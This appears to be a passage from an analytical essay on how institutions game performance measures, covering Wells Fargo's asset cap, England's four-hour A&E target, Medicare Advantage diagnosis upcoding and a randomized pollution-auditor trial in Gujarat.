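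The directors were also judging events that happened while they oversaw the bank. They admitted that they should have centralised risk management sooner, demanded more detailed plans from managers and pressed harder for Tolstedt's removal, but said that managers had misinformed them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that the report did not identify the root causes. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed on her lawyers' advice, so the report largely lacks her account.

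### After the asset cap

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing its total assets above their level at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. This cap applied to the whole bank, which gave senior executives a strong reason to complete the reforms. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025, after reviewing the work and requiring an outside review. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and strict supervision, and warned in his *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination* (2025) that all three would have to continue.

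On 5 March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its 2018 action. That left the bank without a public consent order for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). After the cap ended, House Financial Services Committee Democrats wrote to the Federal Reserve listing other penalties against the bank, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interests of investment clients. That fine concerned a different business, so it provides little evidence about the branches.

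The Federal Reserve's announcements are evidence of better governance, but they include no figures for unauthorised accounts or for sales pressure under the new pay plan. Even if staff opened few false accounts between 2018 and 2025, it would be hard to credit the end of sales goals. New accounts bring in deposits, and because the bank could not increase its total assets in those years, it probably had less reason to press staff to open accounts. The period since June 2025 is a better test of the new plan because the bank can grow again.

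## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Wells Fargo dropped its sales targets within weeks of the scandal. England's National Health Service (NHS) has for more than twenty years kept its target that patients should leave accident and emergency (A&E) departments within four hours of arriving, although researchers documented gaming early on. There is fairly good evidence both that hospitals gamed the target and that the target saved lives.

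### The limit and the sanctions

In its NHS Plan of 2000, the government promised that by 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in A&E and the average wait would fall to 75 minutes, according to the King's Fund, a health think tank. The clock starts when a patient arrives and stops when the patient goes to a ward, another hospital or home, so the four hours include treatment as well as waiting. From December 2004 hospitals had to meet the limit for 98 per cent of patients. In November 2010 the government lowered this to 95 per cent.

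Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the early system "targets and terror". From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that hospitals could also earn investment funds by meeting the four-hour target early. By 2011/12, a hospital was fined in any week when it fell below 95 per cent, at about $300 for every patient who had stayed over four hours. The average payment for treating an A&E patient was $140.

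An average department saw about 1,500 patients a week, so 75 of them could stay beyond four hours without a fine. The 76th would have cost the hospital $22,800, and each one after that only $300. Sales quotas create similar jumps. But managers and doctors told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals tried every day to get as many patients as possible out within four hours, so the four-hour limit for each patient probably influenced staff more than the weekly percentage did.

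The target counts a patient who leaves after 3 hours 55 minutes as a success and one who leaves after 4 hours 5 minutes as a failure. Staff therefore have a strong reason to hurry patients who are close to the limit, and much less reason to hurry those who have just arrived or already passed it. Hospitals installed computer systems that showed how long each patient had been there, and many employed people to monitor these times. The King's Fund cites a 2009 analysis in which 21 per cent of all patients, and 66 per cent of those admitted to a ward, left in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Gruber and colleagues found no such cluster of departures in data from a large American hospital.

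### What hospitals did to meet the target

The cluster could come from faster treatment, unnecessary delay or false records. Bevan and Hood count it as one sign of gaming and describe four others:

- Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period in which the government measured performance.
- They cancelled operations due to take place in that period.
- They left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours.
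- They moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds, to meet a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for admission.

Extra staff do treat patients faster, so the first practice mainly made the figures misleading about the rest of the year. The ambulance queues were worse because patients waited just as long, their time in the queue did not count towards the four hours, and the ambulances could not answer other calls. Bevan and Hood cite a case in which a patient died.

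Their evidence came from doctors' surveys, inspections and press reports, because nobody systematically audited the figures that hospitals submitted. They suspected that central government preferred not to check them. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an official survey said they had. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

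Gruber and colleagues later checked for false records by looking at the last digit of each recorded time. If staff had entered convenient times instead of the real ones, some digits would have appeared too often. They concluded that less than 1 per cent of records were probably wrong. Their data began in 2011, so the check provides little evidence about the earlier gap.

Some of the improvement was probably real. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that the share of patients staying over four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004, while more people were using A&E. It also found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. Bevan and Hood thought it impossible to tell how much of the reported gain was genuine. They wanted to keep targets but add audits of the data, inspectors' visits and some randomness in when and how the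 government checked performance. In a later *BMJ* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) argued that targets had brought real improvements in care.

### A search for side effects

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, to look for gaming and neglect of unmeasured work. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted.

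This is better evidence about the typical hospital than a collection of incidents. It is consistent with those incidents, since a dangerous practice at a few hospitals could easily be undetectable in national data. Neglect of unrecorded work would not show up there either.

### Estimating the effect on deaths

Gruber and colleagues studied the target's effect on patients' health. They had no comparison group, because the government had introduced the target everywhere at once, and no "before" period, because nobody had systematically collected data on waiting times until then. Instead, they used the cluster of waiting times at four hours. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 major A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records.

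1. They counted the visits that ended in each ten-minute interval, and fitted a smooth curve to the intervals before 180 minutes and after 400 minutes. They assumed that the target had not affected patients in those intervals. Between them, the curve estimates when patients would have left without the target.
2. More patients than the curve predicts left just before four hours, and fewer left afterwards. The difference shows how many patients the target moved from one side of the limit to the other.
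3. They fitted similar curves to admissions, costs and deaths, and compared the actual outcomes for patients who left in the fourth hour with the outcomes to be expected without any change in their care.

The third step has to allow for the fact that patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. The expected death rate is

*ρA* + (1 − *ρ*)*B*,

where *ρ* is the share of the group who would have left in the fourth hour anyway, *A* is their death rate without the target, and *B* is the death rate, also without the target, of those who would have left later. Suppose *ρ* is 80 per cent, *A* is 2 per cent and *B* is 4 per cent. The expected rate is then 2.4 per cent. If 2.1 per cent of the group actually died, the target reduced deaths by an eighth. Anyone who compared 2.1 per cent with the original 2 per cent would wrongly conclude that the target had killed people.

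Gruber and colleagues estimate that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in A&E on average, a fall of 8 per cent. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes earlier. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients instead of sending them home. The additional inpatients received little extra treatment on the wards, which suggests that hospitals admitted them mainly to meet the target. These admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

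Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients, and deaths within a year by 3 per cent. The second percentage is smaller mainly because many more patients die over a year, whatever happens in A&E. Gruber and colleagues kept the estimates of 21 minutes and 14 per cent in the 2023 journal version. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* gives the one-year fall as 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The total is large despite the small change in each patient's risk because these figures imply about five million affected patients.

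### How a gamed target can save lives

Admitting patients who do not need a bed is gaming, but the four-hour deadline also made doctors diagnose patients and decide where to send them sooner. A hospital that did not falsify its records had to move patients earlier to improve its figures, whereas a job-training centre could improve its figures just by choosing a date. For some patients, an earlier move meant earlier treatment.

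The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved the lives. To test this, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The target shortened stays by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions but raised their chances of admission by similar amounts, and the reduction in deaths differed a great deal between these groups. The effect on admissions differed between patients who arrived when the wards were crowded and those who arrived when they were not, but the effects on waiting times and deaths hardly did. Most of the reduction in deaths was also among patients with conditions that benefit from rapid treatment.

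This evidence points to shorter waits. In their summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, Gruber and colleagues accept that the comparisons between groups do not prove cause and effect. Severely ill patients differ from others in more than how long they wait.

A 2022 study by Jones and colleagues of more than 5 million patients in England found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used the study to argue against abolishing the target. But the study was observational. The risk it found began at about five hours, so it makes a stronger case for preventing very long waits than for a cut-off at exactly four hours.

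### What the mortality estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If staff had neglected these patients to attend to others close to the limit, the curve would be wrong. Gruber and colleagues tested this by looking at new arrivals when many patients ahead of them were nearing four hours. New arrivals with conditions that usually took more than three hours waited noticeably longer at such times, so staff were shifting attention to patients close to the limit. There was no such effect on new arrivals with quicker conditions. Starting the affected period at any point between 160 and 200 minutes also made little difference to the results.

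The estimate also assumes that the target did not change the outcomes of patients who left well after four hours, and that staff did not choose which patients to hurry based on their risk of dying. The second assumption is harder to defend. In the example above, if doctors had hurried healthier patients, whose death rate would have been 2.5 per cent instead of 4 per cent, the expected rate would be 2.1 per cent. That is the same as the observed rate, so the target would have saved no lives.

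Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption with characteristics that treatment cannot change, such as age. If doctors had hurried younger patients, the average age of those leaving in the fourth hour would have been lower than expected, but it was about as expected. That is reassuring, but doctors could have chosen whom to hurry by how ill patients looked, which age only partly captures.

Even if the estimate is correct, it covers only what would have happened if the four-hour incentive had disappeared while hospitals kept the same staff, computers and funding. It therefore excludes any benefit from the staff and equipment that hospitals added because of the target. It also excludes time patients spent in an ambulance outside, since the recorded stay began when they entered the department.

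### The trial of other measures

NHS England's *Clinically-led Review of NHS Access Standards* (2019) proposed testing alternatives to the four-hour target. Nigel Edwards, chief executive of the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, welcomed the trial and agreed that hospitals had begun moving patients just to meet the target. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine had warned that scrapping it would have "a near-catastrophic impact on patient safety", according to AOL's *NHS names hospital trusts trialling new A&E targets* (2019).

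Fourteen trusts began the trial in May 2019. NHS England's *Publication of May AE data* (2019) lists four measures:

- the time until a first clinical assessment
- the time until critically ill and injured patients receive emergency treatment
- the average time that patients spend in A&E
- the use of same-day emergency care.

The first stage focused on the average. The table shows how the two measures would change if a department with ten patients shortened one patient's stay.

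| Change for one patient | Share leaving within four hours | Average time in A&E |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves after 3 h 55 min instead of 4 h 5 min | Up 10 percentage points | Down 1 minute |
| Leaves after 8 hours instead of 12 | No change | Down 24 minutes |

A target for the average wait gives staff no reason to rush a patient out at 3 hours 55 minutes, and it rewards them for helping people who have already waited too long. But an average can hide dangerous waits. If nine patients leave after two hours and one after 12, the average is three hours, the same as if all ten had left after three. A hospital could also lower its average by speeding up minor cases. If the danger rises steeply after five or six hours, an average gives the longest waits too little weight.

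The trial soon widened, and by January 2020 all the test sites were also timing treatment for conditions such as stroke and heart attack (NHS England, 2020). NHS England had planned to introduce new standards everywhere from spring 2020. An official progress report in October 2019 claimed some positive early results, but the COVID-19 pandemic then delayed further evaluation and public consultation, according to the Health Foundation, a charity. In September 2022 the health secretary, Thérèse Coffey, pledged to leave the four-hour target unchanged. The test sites returned to the national four-hour figures in June 2023.

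The trial could have shown whether a different measure reduced gaming without causing more deaths. However, the fourteen trusts stopped reporting four-hour performance while they tested the new measures, so the national statistics can't show whether more of their patients stayed longer than four hours. The pandemic also disrupted comparisons of hospitals before and after the change.

### The target in 2026

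The standard is still that 95 per cent of patients should leave within four hours. NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions* (2026) reports that 75.4 per cent did so in July 2026. The figure was 61.7 per cent in major departments and 96.8 per cent in urgent treatment centres, which handle common ailments. None of the 120 trusts with a major department reached 95 per cent.

The NHS also set an interim goal of 78 per cent by March 2026, according to the King's Fund, and narrowly missed it. NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) gives the result for that month as 77.1 per cent.

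The four-hour figure now misses much of the problem, because once a patient has waited more than four hours, any further delay leaves it unchanged. Between July 2025 and July 2026 it fell by only one percentage point, from 76.4 to 75.4 per cent, while the number of patients waiting more than 12 hours for a bed after doctors had decided to admit them rose by 34 per cent, to 1,530 a day. Since 2023, NHS England has also published the number of stays over 12 hours from arrival, which makes such delays harder to ignore.

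The mortality estimate may not apply to current conditions. It comes from years when close to 95 per cent of patients at most hospitals left the emergency department within four hours, and doctors could often get a patient out sooner by deciding faster. Nearly two in five patients at major departments now stay longer than four hours. If the wards have no free beds, a faster decision may only lengthen the patient's wait on a trolley or move one patient ahead of another.

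### When to keep a gamed measure

The strongest argument for keeping the target is that its estimated benefit is based on death records, which A&E staff cannot improve by changing a departure time. A rise in the four-hour percentage would not be enough to justify keeping it, because gaming alone can produce one.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the target costs roughly £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted for the patient's health), which is about what the NHS will pay for a new treatment. If the target saved only half as many years of life as estimated, the cost per year would double to between £40,000 and £60,000, and the case for the target would look much weaker. That case therefore depends quite heavily on which patients doctors are assumed to have hurried.

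Gruber and colleagues compared the target with having no four-hour incentive. Their results support keeping the target over abolishing it, but they can't show whether a target for the average wait, or a second limit at 12 hours, would save more lives. Some gaming can also be reduced without changing the limit. For example, hospitals have little reason to bring in extra staff for a special measurement period now that NHS England publishes results every month.

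A new trial could compare the alternatives directly if NHS England chose the test hospitals at random and made them keep reporting four-hour results alongside the new measure. The trial would also need to count deaths at every hospital and time ambulance patients from the moment the ambulance arrived, so that any time they spent queuing outside was included in their wait.

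## Payment cuts and deleted diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers earn more when they record more illnesses, even if their members receive no more care. The US government has tried four responses to the gaming this encourages. Because all four were tried in the same scheme, they are easier to compare than the four-hour target and its alternatives, which NHS England's trial ended without clearly comparing.

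Medicare normally pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide. People who qualify can instead join a private plan through Medicare Advantage, and 55 per cent had done so in 2025. Medicare then pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member. These payments will total about $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual review by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

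### What one more diagnosis is worth

If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. To discourage this, Medicare pays more for members with greater health risks, as NBER's *Upcoding* explains. It multiplies a base rate by a *risk score*, which depends on characteristics such as the member's age and sex and on the illnesses recorded in the previous year. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sorts diagnoses into categories and gives each category a weight.

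MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. In 2022 an insurer would have received $6,726 for his age and other personal characteristics and $1,284 for diabetes without complications, a total of $8,010. If his records also showed vascular disease, the insurer would have received another $3,620, raising the payment by 45 per cent to $11,630. The extra code does not oblige the insurer to treat him differently. If the vascular disease needs no treatment, the insurer keeps the $3,620, less the cost of finding the diagnosis.

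Insurers have several ways to find diagnoses. They pay staff to search patients' medical records (a *chart review*), and they assess members' health at annual check-ups or at home. Some pay doctors to confirm diagnoses the insurer has suggested, and some buy the doctors' practices. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in chart reviews brought insurers $24 billion in 2023, and that those found only in health assessments brought in $15 billion.

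### Why accurate records can lead to overpayment

Knowingly submitting a false diagnosis is fraud, but many of the extra diagnoses may be true. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to write down every condition, so private insurers may just keep better records. This difference is a problem because CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare's less complete records.

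Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 have a condition that adds $3,000 to a basic yearly cost of $9,000, and doctors in traditional Medicare record the diagnosis code for only 10 of them. Those 10 cost $12,000 each. The other 90 cost $9,333 on average, because 10 of them have the condition but no code for it. CMS would therefore pay insurers $9,333 per person plus $2,667 per code, which for this group adds up to its actual cost of $960,000. An insurer with 100 identical members who records all 20 cases receives $986,667. Medicare overpays by 2.8 per cent even though every diagnosis is correct.

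Better records may still help doctors care for patients. But they justify higher payments only if the members are sicker than people in traditional Medicare with the same codes and characteristics, and the example assumes the two groups are equally healthy.

### Estimating the extra recording

Sicker people might choose private plans, so simply comparing risk scores between private plans and traditional Medicare could mislead. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, instead examined how the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county changed as private plans gained a larger share of them. Switching to a private plan doesn't in itself change a person's health, so it should not change the county's average. If the average rises as more people switch, the likely reason is that private plans record more diagnoses.

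Suppose private plans' share of a county's population rises from 20 to 40 per cent and the county's average score rises from 1.02 to 1.04. A fifth of the population moved and the average rose by 0.02, so the scores of those who moved must have risen by about 0.10 on average, or 10 per cent. This reasoning would fail if health had worsened most where private plans grew fastest, but Geruso and Layton concluded that declining health did not explain the rise.

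UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) estimates that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. It also reports that scores were highest in plans with the closest ties to doctors, such as those that doctors owned.

MedPAC compares members of private plans with people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution such as a nursing home. It attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to how diagnoses are recorded. By this method, private plans' scores were 17 per cent too high in 2023 and 14 per cent too high in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10 per cent for 2026. MedPAC expects the cut that CMS already makes to reduce the 2026 excess to about 4 per cent, worth $22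 billion.

Insurers can object that their members are sicker than others of the same age and sex, which may explain some of the extra diabetes codes they report, but probably not the extra codes for obesity or kidney disease. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory data to check five conditions. Diabetes was more common among members of private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Kronick and colleagues found that private insurers reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often.

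CMS's leaders have published a much lower estimate of the excess, 1.5 to 2 per cent, according to Buck (2026) in the memo *MedPAC*, written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage. If that is the excess before the existing cut, Medicare is already taking back too much. If it is the excess after the cut, insurers are still overpaid, but by less than half of MedPAC's estimate. MedPAC's figures also change from year to year. In March 2025 it put the excess for that year at 16 per cent, and a year later at 12 per cent, partly because new data showed slower growth in recording.

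### One cut for every insurer

Since 2010 CMS has reduced every private plan's risk scores by the same percentage. The cut began at 3.41 per cent and has been about 5.9 per cent since 2018. This is the minimum the law allows, and CMS has never made a larger cut.

The cut lowers the reward rate, reducing the payment for the man's vascular disease from $3,620 to $3,406. An insurer that could find the diagnosis with a $100 chart review would still gain more than $3,300. CMS would have to cut payments by about 97 per cent to make the review unprofitable, and no insurer would then cover him. A uniform cut can recover money from insurers as a group, but it hardly reduces what each gains from adding another code.

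The payment cut also applies equally to insurers that record diagnoses differently. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, who would cost $10,000 each in traditional Medicare. One records diagnoses as doctors in traditional Medicare do, and the other records enough extra diagnoses to raise its risk scores by 20 per cent.

| Uniform cut | Payment to the restrained insurer | Payment to the aggressive insurer | Average |
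|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| 5.9% | $9,410 | $11,292 | $10,351 |
| 9.1% | $9,091 | $10,909 | $10,000 |

With the larger cut, the average payment is correct, but the payments to both insurers are wrong. The restrained insurer loses $909 per member because of diagnoses its competitor recorded.

MedPAC's figures for 2024 show a similar pattern. For about half of the insurers, the payment cut was larger than what they had gained by recording extra diagnoses, but these insurers covered only 16 per cent of members. Among the ten largest insurers, recording ranged from about 8 per cent below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20 per cent above it. An insurer with low recording may be honest or just bad at paperwork, and the cut penalises it either way.

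The difference also affects competition, because an insurer that offers standard care for less than Medicare's maximum payment gets part of the gap to spend on extra benefits. In another of MedPAC's examples, two insurers cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month. The insurer with a risk score of 0.97 has $15 a month per member for extras such as dental care, while the one with a score of 1.03 has $52. The first insurer can improve its offer by recording more diagnoses, and a uniform cut does not discourage it from doing so.

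MedPAC has suggested sorting insurers into high, medium and low groups by how many diagnoses they record, and cutting payments more for the groups that record more. Several organisations asked CMS to do something similar for 2027, and CMS replied that its analysis had found the uniform minimum cut sufficient. Grouping would take less than a uniform cut from insurers that code with restraint. But each group's cut would depend on how far its members' risk scores exceeded what their age and sex predicted, so grouping could also penalise an insurer whose members really were sicker.

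The uniform cut has not stopped the growth in recording. Private plans' excess recording grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year between 2019 and 2023, while the cut stayed at 5.9 per cent. The excess might have grown slightly faster without the cut, but the $3,406 example gives little reason to expect a large difference.

### Removing the codes that are easiest to inflate

In 2024 CMS began to phase in a revised risk model called V28. Under V28, CMS stopped paying for some diagnoses that private insurers recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did, rather than paying less for every diagnosis. One of the dropped diagnoses was angina, a type of chest pain, which the 20% of private contracts with the most intensive recording had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare.

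CMS kept other codes but gave them equal weights. Compared with traditional Medicare, private insurers had recorded diabetes without complications less often and diabetes with complications far more often, which suggested that they were choosing the higher-paying category. V28 pays the same for both, so an insurer gains nothing from choosing diabetes with complications, though it still gains from adding a diabetes code. Geruso had recommended this kind of change in 2015, and it follows the principle of putting less weight on data that are easy to manipulate.

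MedPAC calculated that 2024 risk scores were about 18 per cent too high under the old model and 9 per cent too high under V28. The table groups insurers by how intensively they recorded diagnoses under the old model, compared with traditional Medicare.

| Recording under the old model | Share of members | Change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below | 0.2% | +0.3 |
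| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

V28 therefore took the most from the insurers that recorded the most, and little or nothing from those that recorded less than traditional Medicare, whereas the uniform cut took 5.9 per cent from the latter. The targeting was imperfect. Insurers only slightly above traditional Medicare lost more than those between 5 and 15 per cent above it, and three insurers that were all between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent above it under the old model ended up 8.6, 0.5 and 11.8 per cent above it under V28.

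Some of the pattern may be statistical, because insurers with unusually high scores under one model will tend to look less extreme under any other. The comparison is also weak evidence of how insurers will adapt, because they collected the diagnoses in 2023, before V28 affected any payments. CMS removed some easily inflated codes from an earlier model between 2014 and 2016, and MedPAC found that the excess then grew faster for a time. MedPAC assumes in its projection for 2026 that recording will continue to grow at its recent rate under the old model, so the projection may be too optimistic.

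Deleting codes also removes information about how sick members are. If complicated diabetes costs more to treat and no other code makes up the difference, V28 gives insurers a reason to prefer members with the milder form. Risk scores exist to prevent such preferences, so CMS will bring back some of the original problem if it keeps deleting codes. Better codes also don't eliminate all overpayment. MedPAC attributes a further $57 billion of overpayment in 2026 to the tendency of people who join private plans to need less care than others with the same risk score, even before insurers add any codes.

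### Audits with small samples

CMS requires a diagnosis to come from a hospital visit or a face-to-face appointment and to be supported by the patient's medical record. For payments up to 2017, it audited about 5 per cent of contracts a year, examined the records of 201 members in each, and reclaimed only what it had overpaid for those members.

Suppose Medicare overpays an insurer by $500 for each of the 50,000 members in one contract, or $25 million in all. If CMS audits the contract, the insurer returns $100,500. If the chance of an audit is one in twenty, the insurer returns about $5,000 on average.

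These audits were small, but most of them found overpayments. MedPAC reports that CMS audited 37 contracts for 2007, found overpayments well above 10 per cent in most of them and recovered $13.7 million. Journalists used a freedom-of-information request to obtain preliminary results from 90 audits for 2011 to 2013, which showed net overpayments in 71.

In 2023 CMS issued a rule that would let it apply a sample's error rate to a larger group of members, starting with payments for 2018. The insurer in the example might have to return millions under this rule. But the rule also dropped an allowance CMS had announced in 2012 for looser record-keeping in traditional Medicare, and the insurer Humana sued. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in September 2025 because CMS had not followed the required procedure in justifying the change. CMS had filed a notice of appeal by March 2026. It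 has expanded its audits from 58 contracts for 2018 to 355 for 2019.

Insurers have therefore never had to repay as much as the rule would allow, and nobody knows whether the prospect of doing so would change how they record diagnoses. Audits also can't recover money paid for accurate diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare would have left out, because the medical records support those diagnoses.

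### Which records count in 2027

CMS can also change which records count towards the risk score. In January 2026 it proposed to ignore diagnoses from *unlinked* chart reviews, which do not identify the appointment or hospital stay where a doctor made the diagnosis. CMS published its final decisions on 6 April in the *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026).

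| | Proposed in January 2026 | Decided in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cut | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Risk model | Recalculate weights from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending | Keep V28 as it is |
| Unlinked chart reviews | Ignore their diagnoses | Ignore them, except for members who have switched from another Medicare Advantage insurer |
| Audio-only appointments | Ignore their diagnoses | Ignore their diagnoses |

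Under the rule on chart reviews, a diagnosis can raise an insurer's payment only if the insurer links it to a recorded appointment. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023 for payment in 2024. CMS looked for an appointment or stay involving the same patient and the same billing provider within three days, and found none for about 85 per cent of them. Some of those diagnoses may not have come from an appointment, but in other cases the insurer may have failed to submit a record of a real one, so the 85 per cent is not a measure of fraud.

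Most organisations that commented on the proposal opposed it. They said that technical problems could prevent them from linking valid diagnoses, especially at smaller insurers, and that some chronic conditions do not lead to a claim every year. CMS replied that insurers must already report every service, including those that produce no claim, and can still add diagnoses through a linked review. It accepted that an insurer may lack the previous year's records for a member who has just switched from a competitor, and made the exception for that reason.

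Insurers also warned that changing the rules too quickly would disrupt plans and reduce benefits or raise premiums. AMGA, which represents healthcare providers, said that 1.8 million members in 2024 had plans that were not available in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS gives Medicare Advantage rates a 2.48% bump for 2027 plan year*. Losing a plan is a burden for those members, but the figure does not show how many plans closed because of changes to risk scores. MedPAC notes that total membership rose by 1.3 million between July 2024 and July 2025. Insurers' funds for extra benefits also reached a record in 2026, despite the full introduction of V28, because insurers adjusted the prices they bid to provide standard care.

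CMS backed off its proposed change to the risk model, saying that insurers needed more time to adjust to V28. It also acknowledged that a model becomes less accurate with age and that waiting makes the eventual change larger. The average payment increase for 2027 rose from a proposed 0.09 per cent to a final 2.48 per cent, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. Neither figure includes growth in risk scores, which CMS (2026) had expected to add another 2.45 per cent. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) puts the total increase, including that growth, at nearly 5 per cent, or about $26 billion.

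The chart-review rule may save less than MedPAC's $24 billion estimate suggests, because that estimate also covers linked reviews, which still count. One commenter warned CMS that insurers could convert unlinked records into linked ones. CMS replied that it intended the rule to improve data integrity and was not aiming for any particular effect on risk scores. Diagnoses found only in health assessments also still count, although MedPAC has recommended excluding them since 2016.

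There are no results yet, because payments for 2027 depend on diagnoses from 2026, which insurers can submit until at least the end of January 2028. If linked chart reviews increase by about as much as unlinked ones fall, insurers will have documented the same diagnoses more fully and Medicare will have saved little. A fall in the total number of diagnoses that come only from chart reviews would be better evidence that the rule had worked, unless insurers recorded the same conditions through health assessments instead.

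## Changing who chooses and pays pollution auditors in Gujarat

Medicare Advantage insurers supply the diagnoses that determine their own payments. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had slightly less control over their pollution figures. An outside auditor had to take the readings, but each factory chose and paid its auditor. In 2009 a group of economists and the state's regulator ran a trial in which a randomly selected half of the factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The pollution limits and penalties stayed the same.

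### Auditors who needed the factory's business

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the original audit scheme, which the High Court of Gujarat created in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a certified audit firm each year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), the state's environmental regulator.

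The court had barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed GPCB to withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But a factory could still look for a lenient auditor and pay only for the report it wanted, so an auditor known to be strict would have lost business.

Factories that gave a price said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. GPCB considered the reports too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them. The factories then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that GPCB did nothing with them, but they lost.

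### Readings just below the limit

To find out how inaccurate the reports were, the researchers sent technicians from independent engineering colleges on unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the factory. They called these visits backchecks.

The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73 per cent of factories at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and only 7 per cent above it. Only 19 per cent of the backchecks fell in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit. The auditors' readings clustered below the limit much as departures from English emergency departments clustered before four hours. If factories had been doing just enough cleaning to comply, or officials had set the limit at a level that most factories already met, the backchecks would have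 clustered there too.

The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had therefore made clean factories look dirtier than they were, probably because making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking a real one.

Across eight air and water pollutants, 56 per cent of the backcheck readings were within the limit, and the share was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports.

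### The new rules

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an average audit and a small profit.
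3. Technicians backchecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be checked.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The accuracy score was the average difference between an auditor's readings and the backchecks, adjusted for how much each pollutant normally varied. An auditor who understated one pollutant could therefore, in principle, improve the score by overstating another. The scheme ran for only two years and the bonus for one, so auditors had little time to exploit this.

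### Honest reports and cleaner water

Under the new rules, false reports that a factory was within the limit fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The auditors still misreported some readings. They put 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, where the backchecks found 14 per cent.

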